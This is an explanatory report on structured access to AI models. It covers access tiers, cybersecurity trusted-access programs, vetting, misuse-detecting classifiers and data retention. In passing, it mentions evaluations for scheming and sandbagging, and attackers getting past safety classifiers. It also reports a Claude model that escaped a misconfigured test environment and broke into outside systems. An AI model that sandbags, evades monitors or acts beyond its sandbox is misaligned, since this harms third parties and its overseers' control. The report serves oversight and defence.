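# Monitoring for Misuse in Structured Access to AI Models: Who Detects It and Who Responds

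## What is structured access, and who takes part in it?

Structured access means letting outsiders use or study an AI model without giving them a copy. The developer, the company that trained the model, keeps its weights (the file of numbers that makes it work) on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Outsiders send requests and get answers under set conditions. Anyone with a commercial chatbot account has a limited form of this access, but the term is mostly used for more deliberate arrangements. A university group may want to study why a model gives false answers. A testing firm may want to know, before release, whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. A software company's security team may want a model that finds holes in the company's code, which the developer would rather not release to the general public.

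These people often get abilities that ordinary customers do not, so misuse by one of them, or by someone who has obtained their login, can do more damage. The developer, the cloud platform that delivers the model, the user's own institution and the government could each plausibly detect misuse and respond to it, but people who study structured access have only begun to work out which of them should do what.

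### The tool without the plans

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) described the idea as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", which the developer builds by technical and often bureaucratic means. The arrangement has to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and stop the user from getting around that limit by altering the model or building a similar one.

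A model's weights are information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, but on the right computer they are also a tool. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them the information needed to copy or modify it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. An older example is the laboratory that prints DNA to order. It sends customers the DNA but keeps the machine, and it can screen each order for anything that looks like a weapon.

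Releasing only part of the information does not achieve the same thing as structured access. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate any. Users could not generate text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. No amount of information would have allowed only the good uses.

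Shevlane divides the developer's limits into controls on use and controls on modification and reproduction. Use controls can be built into the software, such as a classifier (a second model that scores outputs) that filters out certain statements. They can also be procedural, such as vetting applicants, capping the number of requests, or forbidding some purposes. Controls on modification protect the use controls, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove the safeguards.

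Monitoring is possible because the model runs on machines controlled by the developer or its partner, where someone can read each request, score it, compare it with the rules and cut off the sender. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It treated some uses as generally safe (pulling keywords out of a passage), banned others (spam) and judged the rest case by case. As Shevlane points out in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a developer that publishes a model's weights usually cannot know what people do with them. It also cannot take them back. Expiring licence keys give a developer a little control over software on the user's own machine, but they do not let it monitor how people use it.

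A developer that can see the traffic to its model may not review it or keep records of it. Some business customers insist on zero data retention, under which the developer stores no prompts or outputs. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced a system that combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Hosting a model and reviewing its use are separate decisions, and different people may make them.

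### Three kinds of program

Research access came earliest. Outsiders tested how truthful and how biased GPT-3 was through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) cites GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B as models with access programs for researchers in universities, government and civil society. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposed a dedicated "research API" that would keep old model versions available, show the probabilities behind each output and let sufficiently trusted researchers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data.

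In third-party evaluation, an outside organization tests a model before or after release, partly to check the developer's claims about it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the field as young. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR measures how far a model can carry out substantial tasks by itself, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025.

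Trusted-access programs relax some safeguards for verified users whose work is legitimate but dual-use, meaning the same output can protect or harm. For example, code that exploits a flaw in a web browser can help people fix the browser or attack its users. Through one trusted-access program, Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners a preview of Claude Mythos in April 2026. The company was keeping the model from the public because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

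Governments also seek access for themselves. RUSI's June 2026 commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats this as a separate kind of access, alongside access for evaluators and for cyber defenders. In this report's division of duties, governments matter mostly as regulators.

The traffic a monitor can expect depends on the type of program. A study of bias produces fairly ordinary requests, but an evaluator probing for dangerous abilities, or a defender writing exploit code, sends requests that look like an attack even when there is no misuse.

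### How deep the access goes

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three access levels, which Hurel and colleagues then took up. Each level sets how deeply an outsider can access the model, how much the developer discloses about it, and how much time the outsider gets.

At AL1, the outsider can only send queries and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator might ask a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests, questions about a cyberattack.

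AL2 adds fine-tuning and a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word. It also includes the safety classifiers' responses. OpenAI and Anthropic have given several versions of their classifiers, with scores and design details, to the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so that the two bodies could look for weaknesses.

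AL3 gives outsiders access to the model's full internals. They can read and change its activations (the values inside the network as it processes a request) and retrain it toward an objective they choose. For example, an evaluator can use activations to build a detector for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Researchers had shown that such methods are useful on open models, but Charnock and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted this level of access on a closed model.

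Researchers ask for deeper access because shallow access limits what they can find out. Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers and learned that some had dropped whole projects because they lacked access to a suitable model. Others could record what a model did but could not explain why, because they knew little about how the developer had built and trained it. Evaluators can miss a dangerous ability because no number of queries will cover everything a user might type. Output probabilities give them a firmer estimate from fewer samples, and fine-tuning brings out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. Evaluators also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

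The risk of misuse does not rise steadily from AL1 to AL3. In the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, AL1 already includes the helpful-only model and the ability to switch classifiers off, which is all a malicious evaluator would need to get help with a cyberattack. Much of the risk that the deeper levels add is theft, because a user who sees enough of the internals may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Fine-tuning, however, can also make a model more harmful. It would therefore be a mistake to monitor AL1 accounts least closely because of their label.

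Hurel and colleagues include the model's weights in AL3. If those weights leave the developer's servers, the arrangement is no longer structured access in Shevlane's sense, and the developer can no longer monitor the model's use. Charnock and colleagues would avoid this by running the deep analysis through an API or on the developer's premises.

### What each party can see and control

Four parties take part. The access provider is whoever delivers the model to the user. This may be the developer, a cloud platform, a company whose product runs on the model, or an intermediary institution.

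| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests and outputs that reach its servers, if it scans or keeps them | Terms of use, safeguards, request limits, withdrawal of access |
| Access provider, where separate | Its own customers, and the traffic through its platform or product | Who gets a login, and how narrow the service is |
| Researcher or evaluator, with their institution | The real purpose of the work, who on the team holds credentials, the test environment | Staff conduct, credentials, the isolation of the test environment |
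| Regulator | Little, unless it asks or a law requires others to report | Legal duties, its own evaluations, orders to restrict access |

The party that can see a problem is often not the one that could have prevented it. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which a Claude model had reached the open internet and broken into the real systems of outside organizations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The runs were hacking exercises on a simulated network. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but Irregular, the evaluation partner, had misconfigured the environment. Irregular could have prevented the error, but Anthropic had the transcripts that showed its consequences. Anthropic published its findings at the end of July, although the earliest incident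 dated from April.

Regulators can have large powers, but they are the furthest removed from user activity, and a regulator that cannot see individual users has few precise ways to act against one. The EU's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. According to RUSI, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company suspended every customer because it saw no clean way to comply.

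### Four routes to harm

An approved user may have bad intentions from the start. There is little public evidence of this in evaluation programs, though it is the case people tend to picture. Charnock and colleagues describe the malicious evaluator as an extreme possibility and think leaks by outside parties are unlikely. Hurel and colleagues illustrate deliberate harm with a model using a case unrelated to evaluation, in which a criminal used Anthropic's coding tool to develop and sell ransomware. They also warn that developers disclose few incidents, so the lack of known cases is weak reassurance.

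A user can also begin honestly and then exceed the agreed scope. Shevlane imagines a company that gets approval for a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions and later lets it talk about anything. The developer can see the prompts and so could "in theory" notice the change, but someone would have to compare current use with the original promise. A search for obviously dangerous requests might miss the change, because each message may look acceptable on its own.

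In the best-documented recent case, outsiders used access meant for somebody else. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They had reportedly not used it for cybersecurity, and Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). A week later, California's cybersecurity center (Cal-CSIC) noted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic had revoked the access. The center also counted vendor portals as part of the risk of sharing such models. Even careful vetting of approved partners does not stop people who get in through a supplier.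 Hurel and colleagues add that unauthorized access can result from two ordinary weaknesses: stolen credentials, and logins that still work after a project has ended.

Accidental exposure requires no ill will. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without technical limits on copying, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as an accident. Somebody must have uploaded the files, but Meta's loose handling made it easy, and afterward Meta could no longer monitor how the copies were used or revoke access to them. The break-ins from Irregular's test environment also count as accidental exposure, although there the model did the damage and no human misused anything. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards for the test, as it explained in *Improving our alignment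 and security efforts* (2026). Such exposure is not strictly misuse, but it makes misuse possible or does similar harm without it, and the same people have to respond.

### Whose job is each step?

Responding to any of these involves six steps, and the party best placed for one may be badly placed for the next.

- **Admit:** decide who gets access, to what depth and for which purpose.
- **Monitor:** watch use for signs of harm or of drift from that purpose.
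- **Investigate:** find out whether a suspicious pattern is misuse, a stolen login or honest work.
- **Restrict:** limit or revoke the access of a user, an organization or a single credential.
- **Notify:** tell the others concerned, such as the user's institution, the cloud platform or a victim.
- **Report:** inform the government where the law or an agreement calls for it.

In a 2024 paper mainly about the growing gap in computing power between universities and companies, Besiroglu and colleagues recommend structured access as one way for academics to keep scrutinizing models they can't afford to build. One unresolved problem they raise with such programs is the question of "what responsibilities do stakeholders have in monitoring and addressing such misuse". They suggest that universities and industry write standard protocols, perhaps led in the United States by the National AI Research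 Resource, a public scheme that provides computing power, but they don't say who should monitor for misuse or respond to it.

Later surveys have not closed the gap. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list third-party access to models as an open problem and note that broad access may conflict with security. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still includes the question of how to give outside assessors deep access while protecting against misuse. Its list of who should work on this question includes nearly everyone involved: developers' security and evaluation teams, third-party evaluators, audit researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

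## Who gets access, and on what conditions?

Developers decide whom to admit before any misuse occurs, and the later steps depend on how well they do it. An investigator who sees a suspicious request needs to know whose account sent it and what work that person had permission to do, and the developer collects both facts when the person applies. Two large trusted-access programs for cybersecurity, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber (now called Daybreak), have detailed public rules.

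Both are for dual-use work, where a request alone rarely reveals its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who types "find vulnerabilities in my code" and may want either to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it. Because of this ambiguity, developers refuse many honest requests. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cyber work.

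### From invitation to application

At first, Anthropic chose the members itself. Its April launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos Preview to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released such models.

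Inviting well-known companies makes vetting easy because their identities and the importance of their software are already established, but it leaves everyone else without a published standard to meet. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organizations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and by early June the company had expanded it to more than 200 companies and governments. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that it planned to expand access further, giving priority to essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

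Denying access to legitimate defenders can leave software flaws undiscovered. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and the company thinks it is an undercount.

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its older Cyber Verification Program, which had offered vetted security teams reduced safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. Organizations can now apply under written rules. The Glasswing members, whom Anthropic first chose by invitation, move into the highest tier, which has the strictest written entry rules.

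### Anthropic's three tiers

The work in the upper tiers is mostly penetration testing, which means looking for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with its owner's permission. A red team is a group that does this for a living, or for its own employer. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
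| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organizations only | Up to 25 |

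Every applicant has to prove their identity. Individuals show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and business registration number. For Defense Access, applicants then describe their security work and accept the terms, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Two days is probably enough time to check a name against a register, but not to look closely at a team's daily work.

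Red Team Access requires evidence of past work. An established testing firm needs one item from a list, such as an accreditation like CREST or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm with none of these can qualify if it registered its business at least a year ago and publishes information about its testing services. It also needs at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted report, work contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house red team must document the company's security program, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough.

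For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organization "in collaboration with the US government". The applicant must list the tasks it cannot complete with Red Team Access and show that it has permission to test systems of this kind. Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure, so running a power grid, for example, is not enough to qualify for Specialized Access.

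Organizations must also attest to their own security. For Defense Access, they promise to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and to replace API keys, the codes that programs use to log in, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second proof must be one that a fake login page cannot capture, and long-lived keys will be banned. The Red Team tier already requires such phishing-resistant logins, along with company-domain accounts, devices the organization controls, limits on outbound network connections, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on, where staff use one company login for every service, and malware protection on managed devices.

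Some activities are prohibited in all three tiers: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The last ban is less useful than the others because it applies only when users reveal their intent, while Anthropic can often recognize the other activities without knowing the motive.

Members may use the program only for their own organization's security unless Anthropic separately approves each service or product they offer to customers. Anthropic currently accepts two kinds. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and the customer gets only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model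 themselves. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the program, probably because Anthropic has vetted the firm but not its customers.

### The same request at different levels

OpenAI began its program in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI has since renamed the access levels. Under OpenAI's current rules, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red, which is for penetration testing and exploit development, reduces refusals on more models and adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires its own additional approval.

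OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the effect of trusted access with a known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. A user asks for working exploit code and a file explaining it. If the user has ordinary access, the system flags the conversation or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions. If the user has trusted access, the same GPT-5.5 model writes a deliberately vulnerable test server and the code to attack it.

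The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 declines, even for the trusted user, and suggests ways to check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group under stronger verification, builds a tool to attack the live target, tries it on the local test server and reports that it broke in. The request names a website but contains no evidence that the owner agreed to the test, so the model relies on OpenAI's earlier decision to trust that this customer has permission.

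OpenAI later measured the difference on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many of them each setup completed:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
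| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue barely changes the result because it removed only one of two layers of refusal. OpenAI lifted the safeguards around the model that screen cybersecurity requests, but the model itself is still trained to decline some of them. For Red, OpenAI trained a different model. A dishonest member, or a thief with a member's login, would get an answer to 19 out of 20 advanced requests like those in the test, so a lot depends on admission to Red. The test contains only advanced requests, so it does not measure how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work, which is what OpenAI recommends it for.

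### Identity checks and hardware keys

Individuals who apply for Daybreak must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key (a small device that confirms a login). They must also turn on a setting that disables passwords and text-message codes. Existing individual members had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says a few may hold Red access as an exception.

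OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the steps for organizations. The verification company Persona may check the business, and OpenAI then makes its own decision about whether the applicant is eligible and suitable. Organizations with Red access must enforce single sign-on. By default, programs that use GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key should be of little use from a thief's own computer.

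The customer also takes on legal duties. As of August 2026, the contract terms on OpenAI's application form required the customer to warrant that its answers were true and to report any material change. The customer was responsible for everything done with its approved credentials and had to tell OpenAI immediately if it suspected unauthorized use. If a breach of these terms harmed a third party, the customer had to cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual cap on liability.

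Like Anthropic, OpenAI does not let members pass their access on to customers. Companies that want to build the models into security products must go through a separate partner program. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies allowed to do this.

### Biology and safety research

Approval in one field does not carry over to another. Anthropic's program changes only the cyber safeguards, and those for biology still apply in every tier. A penetration tester with Specialized Access who asks about a dangerous virus therefore faces the same limits as any other customer. This makes sense because Anthropic has checked evidence such as a record of reported software flaws, which does not show whether someone works in a secure laboratory or has any reason to handle a pathogen. A program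 for biologists would need its own evidence, probably from the laboratory or university that supervises the work.

Anthropic's program is less suited to safety researchers. A university can apply as an organization, but only for security work. The tiers differ in what the model will answer, not in how deeply users can inspect it, so even Specialized Access remains at AL1, the query-only level. A team studying why a model deceives people would gain little from it. The research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed would suit such a team better, but certificates in penetration testing would be poor evidence for granting access to it. A research plan and a university willing to take responsibility for its staff would be more relevant.

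### Who carries out each condition

The conditions address different routes to harm, and much of the work falls to the customer.

| Condition | Route to harm | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and business checks | Bad intentions from the start | The developer, sometimes through a verification company |
| Evidence of past security work | Bad intentions from the start | The applicant supplies it and the developer checks it |
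| Approved purposes, separate approval for serving customers | Drift beyond the agreed scope | The developer approves and the customer keeps to the terms |
| User caps, access by role or project | Outsiders using someone else's access | The customer's administrator, within the developer's cap |
| Security keys, short-lived API keys, single sign-on | Outsiders using someone else's access | The customer sets them up and the developer's software checks some of them |
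| Controlled devices, limits on outbound connections | Accidental exposure | The customer's organization |

Both developers also make data retention a default condition, with exceptions, so that they can monitor what members do.

The customer's administrator often decides who gets access. On most business products, approval by Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't turn on access until an administrator assigns it to particular people or projects. The administrator knows who is on the security team, which the developer doesn't. For its two upper tiers, Anthropic limits the choice to people on the team named in the application. If an organization exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the cap. In the lowest tier, the administrator may have no choice, because access on Anthropic's Team plan automatically covers every user, whether or not they do security work.

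### What vetting cannot establish

On its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI describes its checks as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and relies on its other safeguards to reduce the remaining risk.

Verification establishes who someone is and perhaps what they have done before, but not what they intend. A tester with an impeccable record can turn on a former client. Authorization is hard to check too, because permission to attack a system is usually part of a contract between the tester and the system's owner. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that they get such permission for every test, but they confirm this when they apply, before most of those tests have taken place. OpenAI advises its customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorized, and it provides permission settings that can enforce those limits. This should help an honest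 team avoid mistakes, but it does little about a customer who lies about the scope.

Identity checks are still worth having because they make each attempt harder and tie it to a person or company with access, reputation and money to lose. But they work best against people who can be found and sued. Someone using a stolen identity has little to fear from an indemnity clause, and the outsiders who reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor never had to apply.

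Approval also gets out of date. Anthropic lets administrators add people to an approved team without a new application, so it may never assess the newcomers individually. When a tester leaves, the employer has to remove them. Single sign-on helps, since closing one company account can cut off everything connected to it, and a forgotten API key does limited damage if it expires within a week. Individual approvals are harder to keep current because checking a bug hunter's passport and security key won't reveal that they have moved to a less scrupulous employer.

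Some attestations are more reliable than others because software enforces them. Anthropic's console keeps a workspace inactive until it meets the requirements for API keys, and OpenAI's application process checks for the hardware key before it verifies an individual's identity. Anthropic also asks organizations to attest that they have done background checks, but its published rules describe no inspection to confirm this.

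An organization can also make an attestation in good faith and be wrong. One that promises to limit outbound connections can leave a connection open by mistake, as Irregular did in Anthropic's test environment. Regularly testing the boundaries of such isolated environments, as OpenAI advises, would do more to prevent these mistakes than another signed attestation.

### Who gets left out

Strict evidence rules favor organizations that already have the evidence. A large company can quickly produce an annual report, a security certificate and a list of certified staff. An independent researcher who is better at finding flaws may have none of these. In both programs, individuals can't get the most permissive tools through the ordinary application route. At OpenAI, an organization that wants Red access has to ask its account representative, which is easier for organizations that already have one.

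Axios described the two companies as "kingmakers" that now help decide which defenders get the best tools. It also pointed out that selective access lets them make money from models they consider too risky for general release. This financial motive gives outsiders a reason to want criteria they can check, though it doesn't show that the restrictions are unjustified.

OpenAI had answered part of this criticism in April. It wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria and more automated decisions. Its current rules only partly meet that promise. Age, identity and possession of a hardware key are objective criteria, but OpenAI also weighs the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That requires a judgment about how useful the applicant is, which will tend to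 favor famous companies. OpenAI does say that buying its services does not guarantee admission.

Anthropic's rules let independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug hunters apply for Defense Access, which includes the Mythos models. Small testing firms have their own route to the Red Team tier, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. There is a reasonable argument for keeping individuals out of the upper tiers, because an organization has colleagues who may notice something odd and an administrator who can cut off a person's access, while an individual has only themselves. Neither company's rules include figures on who misuses access, so the argument is plausible but not backed by data there.

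The restriction at OpenAI disadvantages independent researchers more as new models come out. With Blue access, they get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol. On GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they face the same safeguards as the general public because OpenAI reduces refusals on that model only for Red members. OpenAI says it is working on extending the reduction to Blue members for the earlier Astra model.

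## How do developers detect misuse by approved users?

Once a developer has approved a user, it can no longer treat a dangerous-looking request as a sign of misuse. A penetration tester in Anthropic's Red Team tier may ask for working exploit code most workdays, because Anthropic approved that work. The tester differs from a criminal in whether the target's owner agreed to the test, whether the job fits the approved purpose, and what else the account has been doing.

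OpenAI has made any expansion of its program depend on knowing more about who the user is, what they are targeting and what permission they have for the work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift in focus from what the model can do to who gets to use it. But most identity checks happen at the start, so developers still have to monitor users in the months that follow.

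In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, written for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes several layers of monitoring and an early form of trusted access, in which vetted customers could get exemptions from some of the classifiers' actions. Anthropic continued to monitor these customers and reserved the right to switch the classifiers back on if it saw signs of misuse.

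Trusted-access programs now do the same thing on a larger scale. The developer deliberately weakens the first layer of defense for approved users, so it relies more on the later layers.

### Classifiers that act during the conversation

A real-time classifier scores a conversation as it happens and can stop the model's answer. To build the ASL-3 classifiers, Anthropic first described forbidden uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that might be acceptable but were close to dangerous ones. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained language models to block the forbidden ones. At first these classifiers covered only biological weapons.

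*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against CBRN misuse in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations into a score. The probe takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. Most traffic never reaches this second stage, which takes more compute.

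The researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. They also paid people to attack it and counted serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
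|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer examined together | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first version in 2025, but the previous generation in their table had already reduced it to 0.073%. The evidence on robustness is thinner than the table suggests. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and a single weakness is too few to estimate a rate with much confidence. Determined people can evade classifiers, and experts outside the paid testing got past the version without the probe.

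None of these figures measures the share of real misuse that the system catches. The closest measure comes from a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from paid attackers, in which about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. Those attackers had no approval and were asking about CBRN weapons, so the result is weak evidence of how well the probe would detect misuse by a vetted penetration tester. The probe also flagged harmless science questions more often than the separate classifiers did. That would be a nuisance in a program for biologists, whose harmless questions often resemble dangerous ones.

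Around the same time, OpenAI introduced its own safeguards for models with "High" cyber capability. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with these safeguards. For the later GPT-5.6 models, the security company NeuralTrust summarizes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's policy. Two of the models also have classifiers that examine activations and can pause an answer while another check determines whether to block it. Unlike Anthropic's probe, which checks for signs of an attack, OpenAI's fast classifier sorts by topic. It would probably send most of a security professional's work to the second model, so it can't do much to narrow down which approved user deserves attention.

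Classifiers still block some activities by approved users. In September 2026 a new member of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program posted the approval email, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). It listed activities that the safeguards would still block, such as mass data theft and command-and-control infrastructure (servers that attackers use to direct hijacked machines). Anthropic has since introduced the three tiers, and what it allows now depends on the tier. Classifiers remain useful for detecting activities that the developer can rule out for every member, but they are much less useful for work that members may do to some systems and not to others.

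### Keeping a record

Detection after the real-time check depends on data retention. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company does this because some misuse, such as an espionage campaign or a long run of slightly altered attempts at the same forbidden request, becomes visible only when the developer examines many requests together. According to the earlier ASL-3 report, experts told Anthropic that a model would contribute to CBRN risk mostly by helping with long processes over repeated conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers have the same limit, because they evaluate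 each interaction separately.

By default, no Anthropic employee can open the conversations that business customers must now let the company keep. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them longer. These limits protect customers, but they also mean that human reviewers will mostly see conversations that automated systems have already flagged.

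The developer's record of what approved users do is also incomplete. A tester can ask for exploit code, copy it to another computer and run it there, and the developer's log may never contain the target's name. If a user works slowly, the earliest, most revealing steps may be gone from the record by the time a later one raises suspicion. A user can also divide a project among several companies' models, so each developer has a record of only part of it.

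### Reviewing conversations later

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards included a second, "offline" monitor that checks stored conversations. Because the user is not waiting for an answer, this monitor can use more computing power and gets better results. It cannot prevent the first harmful answer, but developers can use it to learn how often the real-time classifiers miss misuse or block legitimate work. For a vetted user with an exemption, it may be the first check that applies to their dual-use requests.

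Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In some cases, individual messages revealed little. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to request quotes, look up suppliers and write tender documents, all normal office tasks. But the same user had also asked Claude to write briefings that openly described how to get around European trade controls. Engineers in Yemen developing guided weapons split their work across sessions, so that no single session revealed its full purpose.

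In another case, the operators of more than 20 dating apps used Claude to run over 4,700 invented personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The apps advertised their service as fully human. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed how the operators made money or that they had deceived the customer. The evidence of the scheme was in the relationship between the accounts and the apps.

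Even a complete record may not show what a user's work is for. Anthropic found two researchers using Claude on venoms and toxins that could lead either to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, so it let most of this work through. Anthropic concluded that classifiers cannot reliably identify intent in such technical fields, and that the safest way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-access programs. These programs make users easier to identify, but the developer still has to work out whether any of them is making a poison.

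### Signals from the account

When the content is ambiguous, the developer can look at how much the account is used, where its users connect from, whether its credentials have been shared or stolen, and whether the work still fits the application for access.

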